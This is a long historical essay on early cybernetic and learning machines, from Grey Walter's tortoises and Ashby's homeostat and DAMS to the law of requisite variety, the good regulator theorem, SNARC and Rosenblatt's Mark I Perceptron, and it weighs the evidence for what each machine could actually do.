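### The photographs and the films

The best evidence of what Elmer and Elsie did is a set of photographs Walter took at his house in about 1950. He fixed lighted candles to the tortoises' shells, darkened the room and left the camera shutter open, so each flame traced its tortoise's path on the film. Holland compared these tracks with the circuit and with a typescript of captions, probably Walter's, from 1953 or later.

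Exploring and approaching are easy to recognise. In one picture, Elsie makes about five loops, runs forward for a body's length, loops again and then makes a long, nearly straight run towards the hutch. Others show her entering the hutch from either side. When she meets an obstacle, the candle moves back and forth four or five times before she gets past and reaches the light. That fits pattern O, though Holland notes that it cannot be proved from the track that she stopped responding to the light while getting past.

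Turning away from bright light is much harder to establish. Elsie approaches a lamp and circles it, as Walter said she would. But the steering also restarts whenever the light leaves the photocell's view, so patterns E and P alone could have produced the track. The circling would then be a failure to reach the lamp rather than a search for the best distance. In two other pictures she circles candles that were probably too dim to trigger pattern N, and she may have been bumping into their supports. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) still explains one such track by a combination of attraction and repulsion.

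In the picture with two equal lights, Elsie goes to one candle and then the other, but Holland could find no light in the right place to attract her during the last half of the long run between them.

Walter had fitted the tortoise's headlamp only to show when the steering was working, and it went out whenever the photocell found a moderate light. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the headlamp's reflection and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the tortoise resumed exploring and the lamp came on again, and this cycle made the tortoise flicker and jig. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this could justifiably credit it with recognising itself.

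One of the candle photographs, captioned "the famous mirror dance" in the picture archive of the University of the West of England (UWE), shows Elsie at a mirror. Holland, who edited that archive, rejected this reading in his 2003 paper. The brightest light in the mirror was the candle, which did not go out when Elsie approached. Her track also shows her moving regularly towards the mirror and back, unlike the irregular path Walter had drawn. She was probably approaching the candle's reflection, hitting the glass and recoiling.

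The candles probably also caused at least part of the courtly dance that Walter described between Elmer and Elsie. He said each was attracted by the other's headlamp and put out its own, but the tortoises responded to candles too, as Elsie showed by chasing the reflection of hers in a polished fire-screen.

The mirror dance may well have happened without a candle, since the circuit predicts it, but calling it self-recognition is harder to defend. Light travels from the lamp to the mirror and back to the photocell, and anything else that returned the lamp's light would also sustain the loop. For the circuit, the reflection differs from another light only in that it disappears when the tortoise's own lamp goes out. Walter suggested that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's effect on the surroundings. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the tortoise has no means of using the effect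 it produces.

The BBC newsreel of 1950 makes the tortoises look more capable than they were. Holland found that obstacle avoidance did not work on one of them and that part of the film runs at double speed. In the last sequence Elsie drives straight into her hutch without the usual loops, and somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering to get that result. Rettschlag noticed that in this film and another from 1951, a tortoise sometimes needs a human hand to correct it.

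The tortoises could be disappointing in person. Six new ones followed in 1951, and some went on show at the Festival of Britain. According to the Science Museum's *tortoises and turing*, the machines were unresponsive when Turing visited with friends, and Robin Gandy joked that one was suffering from general paralysis of the insane. UWE's *The Grey Walter Online Archive* expresses confidence that two working replicas built in 1995 reproduce the original behaviour accurately. The replicas are good evidence that the design works, but their builders used modern motors in place of the troublesome original type, so they provide little evidence of how often Elmer and Elsie failed.

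The publicity hurt the tortoises' scientific reputation. Boden writes in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that it put off even some members of the Ratio Club, and that most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys for almost thirty years. Walter also never published a full account of what he thought they proved.

### Behaviour that nobody wired in

Walter's notes describe a tortoise in a room with several light, low obstacles between it and a lamp. As it moves towards the lamp, veers off and returns, it gradually pushes the obstacles aside, and sometimes leaves them lined up neatly against the wall. The machine has no rule for tidying, and the result depends on the weight of the obstacles and the position of the wall as well as on the circuit.

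The case for behaviour arising from interaction therefore survives Holland's corrections. The machine had two thresholds and a switch, though an observer who saw only its track might suppose that it had a map or a plan. Builders of behaviour-based robots took up this lesson in the 1980s.

The tortoises are good evidence that a brain can leave part of its work to the body and the surroundings. Much of the variety in their behaviour came from things such as the turning photocell, the trailing rear wheels, the loose shell and the furniture. Walter had set out to test a slightly different idea, that a richly connected brain can do more than a larger but more simply connected one. Apart from the link through the shell switch, the tortoises provide little evidence on that question, because there were very few connections between their two valves.

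The tortoises also did not learn. Their wiring was fixed, and an encounter left no trace except about a second of extra oscillation after a bump. A tortoise that had gone round the same stool a hundred times would treat it the next time as if it were new. In Ashby's terms, the machine was at best stable, but not ultrastable. Walter mentioned that a builder could reverse the effect of light by swapping the photocell's connections. Unlike a homeostat, a tortoise wired that way by mistake could never correct itself.

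### CORA

Walter tried to give the tortoises the ability to learn by adding a separate circuit, CORA (Conditioned Reflex Analogue). As a young man he had worked with students of Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. His Scientific American article *A Machine that Learns* (1951) presented a tortoise fitted with such a circuit as a new species, *Machina docilis*.

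CORA received two signals, one that already produced a response, such as a flash of light, and one that at first produced none, such as a whistle. The circuit stretched the whistle's signal so that it outlasted the sound, and shortened the flash's signal to a brief pulse when the flash began. The two overlapped only if the flash came soon after the whistle, so the machine did not learn when the whistle came after the flash.

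Because a single overlap could be a coincidence, CORA added up the overlaps as an electric charge, which leaked away if the overlaps were too rare. When the charge passed a threshold, it set off an oscillation in another part of the circuit, and this oscillation was the memory. While it lasted, the whistle alone produced the response to light. The oscillation and the association gradually died away unless the whistle and the flash occasionally occurred together. This was a form of the "active" memory that McCulloch and Pitts had described.

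Walter also compared CORA's behaviour to pattern recognition, because it responded to part of an association as if the whole were present. The comparison is weak, because CORA could treat a whistle as a sign of light only if its builder had already provided a channel for that whistle. It could not recognise the same tune in another key, the problem that Pitts and McCulloch had tackled in 1947.

In 1953 Walter told a World Health Organization study group about training a moving model that had to get round a stool to reach its hutch. About a dozen times, he blew a police whistle and kicked the model. When he then took the stool away and blew the whistle, the model avoided the place where the stool had been. When he tried to teach it that one note of the whistle meant an obstacle and another meant food, it withdrew into a dark part of the room. Walter described this as a neurosis, but two circuits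 sending conflicting signals to the motors would be enough to explain it.

It is uncertain whether CORA ever ran in a moving tortoise. The surviving example, which W. J. "Bunny" Warren built at the Burden Institute, is in the Science Museum Group's collection (*Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953*). Boden describes CORA as a static box on a workbench that Walter never built into a mobile tortoise, but she also says that he connected it to the circuitry of a moving one. These statements can both be true if he connected the two only for demonstrations. Rettschlag accepts the story of the stool and treats CORA as both a bench model and an extension of Elsie. Walter's account is detailed enough to make a short-lived mobile version plausible, but it is the main evidence for what such a machine learned, and he does not say how often the lessons failed.

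## Why a larger homeostat would not become a brain, 1950–1970

Ashby himself explained why building a homeostat with a hundred or a thousand units, the obvious next step after one with four, would not work. He held back his criticisms until the eleventh chapter of *Design for a Brain*, where he conceded that the machine was "by no means infallible" and distinguished the failures it shared with animals from those it did not.

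### Failures that animals share

The homeostat reacts to trouble only after it has begun. Ashby imagined adding a relay that would release a powerful spring whenever the magnets passed through a particular position, dragging them off centre. If that position lay well inside the limits, no switch would step as the magnets approached it, and the machine would set off the spring. Traps catch animals for the same reason. A stalking cat gives its prey no sign of danger until the last moment, and a pike chasing minnows behind a glass plate at first keeps hitting the glass because it sees nothing before the blow.

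An ultrastable system also fails if its limits are in the wrong place. Ashby's example was a seven-year-old girl, described by the physicians Boyd and Nie in 1949, who could not feel pain. As a baby she twice broke an arm without complaint. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until the skin came off her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

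The length of each trial also matters, because a system that ends trials too soon will discard a working setting before its effect shows, while one that waits too long may be seriously damaged by a bad setting. The homeostat's switches therefore stepped only every two or three seconds.

Ashby counted such shared failures in the machine's favour, and the girl's case is the most persuasive. His theory predicts that an animal with no alarm to signal harm will keep doing what harms it, even if the rest of its brain is healthy, and her parents saw her do this.

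### Being right about everything at once

Ashby's homeostat had two other failings. Each trial either failed or succeeded completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. The machine also lost each adaptation when it made the next, but a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

A homeostat can avoid forgetting if it finds one setting that suits both its environments. Ashby showed this by reversing a hand-controlled connection from time to time while the machine ran. The first setting failed when he reversed the connection. The next happened to be stable with the connection either way, so further reversals no longer made the switches step. He compared this setting to a snake's way of moving, which works both in undergrowth and in water.

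But such settings are rare. Suppose that one setting in ten suits any given environment, that the chances are independent, and that the machine takes one second on average to adapt to a single environment. For *N* environments the average time is then 10^*N* ÷ 10 seconds:

| Environments | Settings that suit all of them | Average search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 second |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 10 seconds |
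| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 28 hours |
| 20 | 1 in 10^20 | 3.2 billion centuries |

Faster parts barely help. A machine that ran a million times faster would still need more than 300,000 years for twenty environments.

Assuming independence makes the figures too high, because real environments resemble one another. If a setting that suited the first environment had an even chance of suiting each of the others, the machine would need only about six days for twenty environments, but still far longer than the age of the universe for a hundred.

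Running out of settings is a smaller problem than searching through them. Ashby calculated that a man who used ten new ways of behaving every second for seventy years would need only 35 two-way switches, which have 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, combinations. The real homeostat would run out much sooner because it had only 390,625 combinations. If one in ten suited any given environment, about four would suit five environments, and probably none would suit six.

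Adding variables has the same effect as adding environments. Ashby considered a system of 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second, and compared three ways in which the whole could succeed:

| How the variables become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2^1000 seconds, or about 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another, keeping each success | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
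| All searching at once, keeping each success | About 11 seconds |

In the last case, about 500 variables are still unstable after one second, 250 after two and one after ten. Ashby's book gives 8 minutes and half a second for the two quicker methods, but these figures contradict his formulas. He estimated the time for the parallel search as the average for a single variable, which is two seconds, but the slowest of a thousand takes longer. The errors do not affect his conclusion. A crystal forms in a reasonable time because each molecule that happens to arrive in the right position stays there. It would never form if billions of molecules all had to fall into place at the same moment.

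The quick methods depend on keeping each success. In the homeostat, every unit acted on every other, so a new setting in one could upset the rest.

### Parts that work together only some of the time

The simplest remedy is to cut the connections. Ashby described an experiment on sea anemones by the zoologist G. H. Parker. Parker offered the tentacles on one side of an anemone's mouth scraps of meat alternating with scraps of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side accepted the meat and rejected the paper. When Parker moved to the other side, the anemone swallowed both again until that side had learned separately.

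An animal built in this way can improve bit by bit and keep what it has learned. But the experiment also shows that neither side can use what the other learns. Wholly separate parts also cannot co-ordinate. When a learner driver who can barely hold the middle of the road changes gear, the car veers towards the pavement. An experienced driver changes gear without affecting the steering, but still has to use hands, feet and eyes together. Ashby concluded that adaptation needs independence as well as connection.

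Ashby's solution was the *part-function*, a variable that stays constant in some conditions and changes in others. For example, a nerve cell stays silent until its input reaches a threshold. While a variable is constant, it passes no changes on, so it temporarily separates the parts on either side of it. Ashby proved that if only *k* of a system's *N* variables are active at a time, stabilising it is no harder than stabilising a system of *k* variables. A network of a thousand parts with ten active at once would therefore present a series of ten-variable problems.

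Ashby used the term *multistable* for a system of many small ultrastable systems joined through part-functions. He worked out that it would keep an old adaptation while making a new one only if a "wall" of constant variables separated the variables that carry out the old behaviour from every switch that the new learning had changed. In 1956 he recorded in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that he had found a better proof that learning parts must be separate in this way.

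Ashby used three homeostat units to show how parts could take turns interacting. Unit 1 was connected to units 2 and 3, and bars across the dishes of units 2 and 3 let their magnets move to one side only. When unit 1's magnet was above its central line, unit 1 interacted with unit 2 but not unit 3. Unit 1 would stop changing its connections only when it had a setting that worked with both of the other units.

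The original difficulty returns here on a smaller scale. A part with two neighbours needs a setting that suits both, and one with twenty neighbours requires the twenty-environment search in the table above. Ashby's remedy therefore works only if most parts interact with few others. He showed that part-functions make this possible, but not that a network joined at random would divide itself up usefully.

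### DAMS

In July 1950 Ashby began planning a machine to test the idea. He called it DAMS, for "dispersive and multistable system". He used *dispersion* to mean that different stimuli activate different sets of parts, as when visible light excites the eye and longer-wavelength radiation excites the skin. According to ashby.info's *Other Index 4*, a transcription of his index cards, DAMS consisted of 100 valves connected at random.

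Neon lamps provided the part-functions. A neon lamp passes no current until the voltage across it reaches a threshold, so it can disconnect two valves at one moment and connect them the next. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, explains that Ashby wanted the parts that had already adapted to become isolated while the others kept searching.

Ashby first tried to design the machine on paper, but the possibilities became too complicated to follow. He then decided that designing it in detail contradicted his own theory, and that he should "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust".

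According to his journal summaries, also on ashby.info, Ashby wrote on Christmas Day 1950 that the thirteenth version worked, and the next day he was studying a kind of stability in the number of lit neons. In January 1951 he disagreed with Wiener, who expected such a network to fall into repeating cycles often. Ashby expected few cycles. By March, according to Malapi-Nelson, DAMS had ten valves and Ashby found it "exceedingly difficult to understand".

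The main weakness of DAMS was that it had too few resting states, in which a system can settle and stay. A system with only one resting state returns to it whatever has happened, so it cannot keep a record of the past. Ashby concluded in May 1951 that DAMS would have few resting states. In July he traced the shortage to feedback within the network, because a system whose parts form a closed ring is likely to have very few. In August he wrote that a system needs "plenty of independence" among its parts to have many resting states. The connections that made the machine act as a whole therefore also limited its memory.

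By the end of 1951 Ashby had taken DAMS down at least once for what he called "uniformisation", and had concluded that it was too small to show multistability. He neglected it from March 1953 until August 1956, then planned a second version. One of his last cards on the original machine reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". ashby.info's *Other Index 4½* includes a card for the second version that reads "My artificial brain must concentrate on selection", and *Other Index 13* lists a later decision to build it.

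Malapi-Nelson says that DAMS behaved chaotically and never reached stability by itself. The entries of December 1950 seem to conflict with this, although "works" may mean only that the circuit ran. Malapi-Nelson is probably right on the more important question of whether DAMS could learn a second task while keeping the first, because none of the cards on DAMS records it doing so.

Ashby gave no single reason in his cards for abandoning DAMS, but they suggest that the machine's size was a dilemma. It had to be large for its parts to separate into groups, yet he could not understand it even when it was small. He noted in July 1951 that a new and complex system has no "usual" values for its settings, so the experimenter does not know where to begin. He had known the homeostat's equations beforehand and could tell a good run from a bad one, but with DAMS he had no prediction to check and no pattern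 he could recognise.

### How many connections a random network can bear

Ashby had a mathematical reason to expect trouble from large networks. In a linear system such as the homeostat, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables. If the weights are chosen at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, a system of one variable is stable half the time, because it needs a negative weight to oppose its own deviation.

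A system of two variables is stable in only a quarter of cases. If *a*₁₂ is the effect of variable 2 on variable 1, and so on, stability requires that the sum *a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂ is negative and the difference *a*₁₁*a*₂₂ − *a*₁₂*a*₂₁ is positive. Changing the signs of *a*₁₁ and *a*₁₂ reverses the sign of the difference, so the difference is positive in half of all cases. Changing all four signs reverses the sign of the sum but leaves the difference unchanged, so the sum is negative in half of those cases.

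In a 1950 paper, *The Stability of a Randomly Assembled Nerve-Network*, Ashby argued that the chance of stability falls towards zero as the network grows. Even if the chance only halved with each new variable, a network of a hundred variables would be stable about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and the chance falls faster than that. Ashby wrote that a brain that worked as a magnified homeostat would, for practical purposes, have "no chance at all" of being stable.

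In that calculation, the individual parts had no tendency to settle. In a short paper in *Nature* in 1970, M. R. Gardner and Ashby made the more favorable assumption that each variable was stable by itself. They varied the "connectance", the share of possible links that were present. They tested systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables on a computer and found that the systems were usually stable up to a critical connectance and usually unstable above it. The change became more abrupt as the number of variables increased.

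The ecologist Robert May worked out the rule for large systems in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972). Let each of *n* variables, if left alone, return to rest at a standard rate of 1. Let a share *C* of the possible links be present, with random strengths that average zero and have a typical size *a* (the root mean square). When *n* is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

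*a* × √(*nC*) < 1,

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

The product *nC* is roughly the number of links each part receives. If a typical link is half as strong as a part's own tendency to settle, each part can receive only about four links, whether the network has a hundred parts or a million. A designer who wants more links per part has to make each one weaker.

May also gave an example that supports Ashby's remedy. A system of twelve variables with 15 per cent of its possible links, placed at random, is almost never stable. If the same number of links is confined to three separate groups of four variables, the system is stable about 35 per cent of the time.

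These results concern small disturbances around one resting point in a randomly connected network. A network that is unstable by May's rule need not destroy itself. Because real parts have limits, it may settle at another resting point or keep cycling. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 that random networks can remain stable with more links if they consist of predator and prey pairs, in which one member's increase helps the other and the other's increase harms it. Each pair is a small negative feedback loop. The results therefore rule out building a brain by adding random connections of fixed strength, but not building a large and richly connected one.

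### The law of requisite variety

By the mid-1950s Ashby was also asking what any successful regulator would need, whatever its parts. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described cybernetics as the study of everything a machine could do, rather than the one thing it happens to do. A biologist concerned with energy asks why a rabbit's egg grows at all, while a cybernetician takes the growth for granted and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit and not a dog or a fish.

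Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities *variety*. His law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes. The following table shows the outcome, labelled *a* to *d*, of each of a regulator's two responses, α and β, to each of four possible disturbances. The regulator can detect which disturbance has occurred.

| Disturbance | Outcome if the response is α | Outcome if the response is β |
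|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* |
| 2 | *b* | *a* |
| 3 | *c* | *d* |
| 4 | *d* | *c* |

A regulator that must produce outcome *a* can do so after disturbance 1 by using α and after disturbance 2 by using β, but it cannot produce *a* after disturbance 3 or 4. At best, it can limit the outcomes across all four disturbances to two, such as *a* and *c*. Rearranging the letters would not help as long as each column contains four different outcomes, because each outcome then appears at most once per column, and so at most twice in the table.

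In general, the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Here that is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. The regulator would need four responses to guarantee a single outcome. Ashby summed this up by writing that only variety can destroy variety.

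The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that Ashby's law of requisite variety is "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences. It sets a minimum number of responses for an artificial brain, however the brain is wired. A machine that must reach the same outcome after a thousand different disturbances needs at least a thousand responses, and enough information to choose between them.

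The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, but often they do not. A thick coat keeps the skin at nearly the same temperature in many different winds, without any response from its wearer. Having enough responses is also necessary but not sufficient. A regulator with four responses may still match them to the wrong disturbances, and finding the right match was what took the homeostat so long.

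### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's last major result on regulation concerned the match between a regulator and the system it regulates. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) noted that many people had suggested the brain might work by building models of its environment. They wanted to prove that it must.

Conant and Ashby began by distinguishing regulation by error from regulation by cause. A centre in a cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. A regulator that waits for an error, as the homeostat did, can never remove all variation, because it needs some error to act. Conant and Ashby called this method "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and wrote mainly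 about regulators that respond to causes.

Let *S* be the state of the system, *R* the regulator's response and *Z* the outcome they produce together. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of *Z*, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system, which means that *R* is a function of *S*.

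The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose that a best regulator, in some state of the system, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. Moving some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one makes the outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the only outcomes and occur 60 and 40 per cent of the time, for example, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and at 70 and 30 per cent it is 0.88. The regulator was therefore not the best.
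2. It follows that all the responses a best regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the others without any loss, and then it has exactly one response for each state.

Conant and Ashby called such a function a model of the system. They admitted that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but considered them unnecessarily complex. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

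The proof establishes much less than the word "model" implies. In the table of disturbances above, a best regulator chooses α after disturbances 1 and 3 and β after 2 and 4. Its responses are a function of the disturbance, so it satisfies the theorem, but nobody could tell from α whether disturbance 1 or 3 had occurred. If a single response worked in every state, the simplest best regulator would always give that response and would still count as a model. The measure of success is also odd, because it rewards only low entropy in the outcome, so a thermostat that always kept the house at the same freezing temperature would score perfectly.

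The theorem does not cover learning or memory either. It assumes that the regulator can respond to the full state of the system, whereas an animal has to infer that state from its senses. The conclusion about the brain therefore does not follow from the proof.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised several of these objections in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proposed a stronger version of the theorem. In his version, the regulator receives evidence about the system, can keep only a summary of it, and is then given one of many possible tasks. Because the summary is made before the task is known, it cannot safely omit anything that might matter later. If the tasks are varied enough, the summary must preserve everything the evidence implies about the probabilities of the system's states. This is much closer to what people normally mean by a model, but the requirement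 comes from the variety of tasks, not from regulation alone.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a related result for artificial agents in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025). They considered an agent that sees the full state of its environment and comes close to the best possible success rate on a wide range of multi-step goals. They showed how to recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. An experimenter offers the agent a choice of two goals, such as making an action succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. The goal the agent pursues indicates which result is more likely. By changing the threshold of 30 until the agent switches, the experimenter can estimate how often the action succeeds. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent more competent.

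Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent good only at goals one step ahead need not contain this information. Their theorem therefore does not imply that a machine like the homeostat, which had one fixed goal and no plans, must contain a model. Even for a capable agent, the theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, not that a separate component of the agent represents the world.

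Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. These beliefs are part of the observer's description, and they may be trivial. An observer could say that a settled homeostat has beliefs in this sense, but its only belief might be that the magnets will stay within bounds if the switches stay where they are.

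## Hardware that learned by changing its connections, 1948–1962

When a homeostat failed a trial, it stepped to the next setting in a random list, regardless of how it had failed. Other designers wanted machines that would change their connections gradually, in a direction based on experience. Most of them also relied on a trainer to correct the machine, whereas Ashby had relied on its surroundings.

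### Turing's unorganised machines

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing suggested that a baby's cortex is an "unorganised machine", with parts connected largely at random, and that education organises it. His simplest example was a net of identical two-input units synchronised by a single clock. A unit's output was 0 if both its inputs had been 1 a moment earlier, and 1 otherwise. Enough of these units, suitably connected, can carry out any logical operation, as McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can. Turing then added a switch to each connection that could pass or block signals, so that a trainer could organise a randomly connected net by blocking the unhelpful connections.

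Another of his designs learned from reward and punishment. It had a table of what to do in each situation, with many entries blank. When the machine reached a blank entry, it filled in a random action and marked it as provisional. A "pleasure" signal made all the provisional entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erased them. The signals carried very little information. If the machine had made nine good choices and one bad one since the last signal, pain would erase all ten.

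Turing worked through an example on paper, giving the machine an external memory and training it to act as a universal computer. He found his method rather disappointing because it was so unlike teaching a child. He had first run the machine for thousands of steps with a constant pain signal to work out which internal state it was in. He hoped to try better methods once electronic computers were available. His report did not appear in print until 1968, so it had little influence on the people who built learning machines in the 1950s.

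### SNARC

Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a trainable net in 1951, when, according to Machine Learning Times, both were graduate students at Princeton. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. It was about the size of a grand piano and held 40 artificial neurons, which a plugboard connected at random. Minsky described the parts of each neuron in an interview for Web of Stories:

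- A potentiometer, or volume knob, set the probability that an incoming signal would produce an outgoing one, from 0 to 1. This was the long-term memory.
- A capacitor charged up when a signal got through and lost its charge over a few seconds. This was the short-term memory.
- A magnetic clutch linked the knob to a motor-driven chain that ran past all 40 neurons, but only if the capacitor still held some charge.

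To reward the machine, someone pressed a button or, according to The Scientist, an outside circuit sent a signal. The motor then pulled the chain, which turned up the knobs of the neurons that had recently fired. If, for example, the charge halved every two seconds and the knob turned in proportion to it, a neuron that fired just before the reward would get the full increase, one that fired two seconds before would get half, and one that fired six seconds before would get an eighth.

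This rule strengthens whatever was active shortly before a success, whether or not it helped. If 20 neurons fired and only five of them contributed to the right turn in a maze, all 20 become more likely to fire again. The useful neurons should gain more over time because they fire before rewards more consistently, but learning is slow because this takes many trials. Minsky later named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem.

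SNARC's performance is poorly documented. Minsky recalled that it learned a maze slowly, and that it could learn some things but not others. He gave no scores, and Machine Learning Times reports that it is unclear how the builders followed its progress. Minsky copied the maze from an earlier machine by Claude Shannon, which had learned its way around with relays, so the title of History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* claims too much. SNARC has a better claim to be the first learning machine made from a network of artificial neurons. After a few experiments, Minsky decided that the theory behind it was inadequate.

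### The Mark I Perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, first described the perceptron in 1957. He applied the word to a whole family of nets rather than to a single machine. *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962) calls a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Rosenblatt had started from the psychologist Karl Lashley's findings, which suggested that the brain spreads a memory over many cells instead of storing it in one place. In a 1960 answer reprinted in *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), he said that his group was interested in duplicating human learning, if that was possible.

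The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's research, and its announcement in 1958 produced headlines such as "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He thought many scientists distrusted the work partly because of the publicity and partly because of the weak mathematics in his early reports.

The Mark I was the hardware version. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, explain how a picture passed through it:

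1. A camera focused the picture on a grid of 20 by 20 photocells. Each photocell closed a relay if it received enough light, so the machine recorded only black or white.
2. Wires ran from the photocells to 512 "association units". Some wires were excitatory, at +24 volts, and others inhibitory, at −24 volts. An association unit switched on if the sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold.
3. Each active association unit sent on a voltage between −11 and +11. A potentiometer set this voltage, and a small electric motor turned the potentiometer. These voltages were the machine's weights, and they held everything it learned.
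4. Up to eight "response units" added up the voltages from their own groups of association units. A response unit switched on if its total was more than a few thousandths of a volt.

With the threshold at 32 volts, for example, an association unit switches on only when it has at least two more active excitatory wires than active inhibitory ones. Five excitatory wires against three inhibitory ones give 48 volts, which is enough, but four against three give only 24.

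An IBM 704 computer used pseudo-random numbers to choose the connections between photocells and association units, then printed a page of instructions for each unit so that someone could plug in the thousands of wires. Hay and colleagues tolerated wiring errors because these should also be random and would not bias the machine. The wiring was random because Rosenblatt wanted to see how much a net could learn without a designer's plan. Random wiring is a doubtful description of the visual system, at least in frogs, where Lettvin and colleagues had found orderly maps and specialised detectors.

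The machine learned slowly because, even at full voltage, a motor turned its shaft about one-sixteenth of a revolution a minute. To erase what it had learned, the operator drove all the weights to a negative voltage, waited about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, and then waited about as long again for the weights to return towards zero.

### The learning rule

An operator could train the Mark I in two main ways. In "forced learning", the operator showed a picture, set the response units to the right answer by hand, and let the motors run for a fixed time. The weights of the active association units rose if the answer was 1 and fell if it was 0. In "error correction", the machine responded first, and the operator changed the weights only if the response was wrong.

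Error correction is now the standard perceptron rule. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if association unit *i* is active and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ its weight, *y* the machine's response and *d* the correct response. After each picture,

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + (*d* − *y*) × *a*ᵢ.

If the machine responds correctly, the weights stay the same. If it responds 0 when it should respond 1, the weight of every active unit goes up by one step, and if it responds 1 when it should respond 0, those weights go down. The Mark I changed the weights gradually, and the operator checked every few seconds whether the response had switched.

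The logical operation OR makes a small example. The response should be 1 if either of two inputs is on. A third unit, which is always on, lets the net shift its threshold. All three weights start at zero, the response is 1 if the sum is above zero, and the trainer goes through the four patterns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. Only four presentations lead to a correction:

| Round | Pattern | Sum | Response | Correct | New weights (first input, second input, constant) |
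|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

After this, all four responses are right and the weights stop changing.

Forced learning fails on the same task. One round through the four patterns gives weights of 2, 2 and 2, because three of the patterns push the constant weight up and one pushes it down. The net then responds 1 to the pattern 00, and further rounds just make all the weights larger. If the trainer shows 00 three times in each round, the weights after one round are 2, 2 and 0, which is correct. Hay and colleagues therefore required equal numbers of examples from each class when they used the simplest form of this method.

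Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives the right response to every training pattern, error correction will find one after a finite number of corrections. Error correction was a great advance on the homeostat's search because each mistake showed which way to move each weight. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a setting exists, and Minsky and Seymour Papert later proved how restrictive that condition can be.

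The random wires from the Mark I's photocells to its association units never changed during training. If no useful combination of photocells happened to feed those units, adjusting the later weights could not supply one. Rosenblatt's book includes a chapter on training both layers of connections with a procedure he called "back-propagating error correction". The procedure relied partly on chance, unlike modern backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

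### What the Mark I could recognise

Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported tests aimed at scanning aerial photographs. The machine had to respond to one "target" shape and ignore everything else. The shapes were upright but could appear anywhere in view. Many of the tests used only half the machine.

| Target | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
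| X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes and textures | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle, among other shapes and textures | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship against a cluttered background | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft inside a protective bank | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

The perfect score for letters is misleading because the machine also responded to every E and every O, and was right on only 47 of the 100 presentations. A machine that never responded would have been right on 90. This machine clearly distinguished some letters, since it responded to every X and only one K in ten, but it was too inaccurate to use for reading.

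The Mark I did much better with aircraft. It was trained on aircraft inside their banks, along with a few examples of empty banks to ignore. It then responded to an empty bank in none of 12 tests, and to an aircraft outside its bank in only 2 of 12. This suggests that it had learned a combination of features, although 12 tests is a small number.

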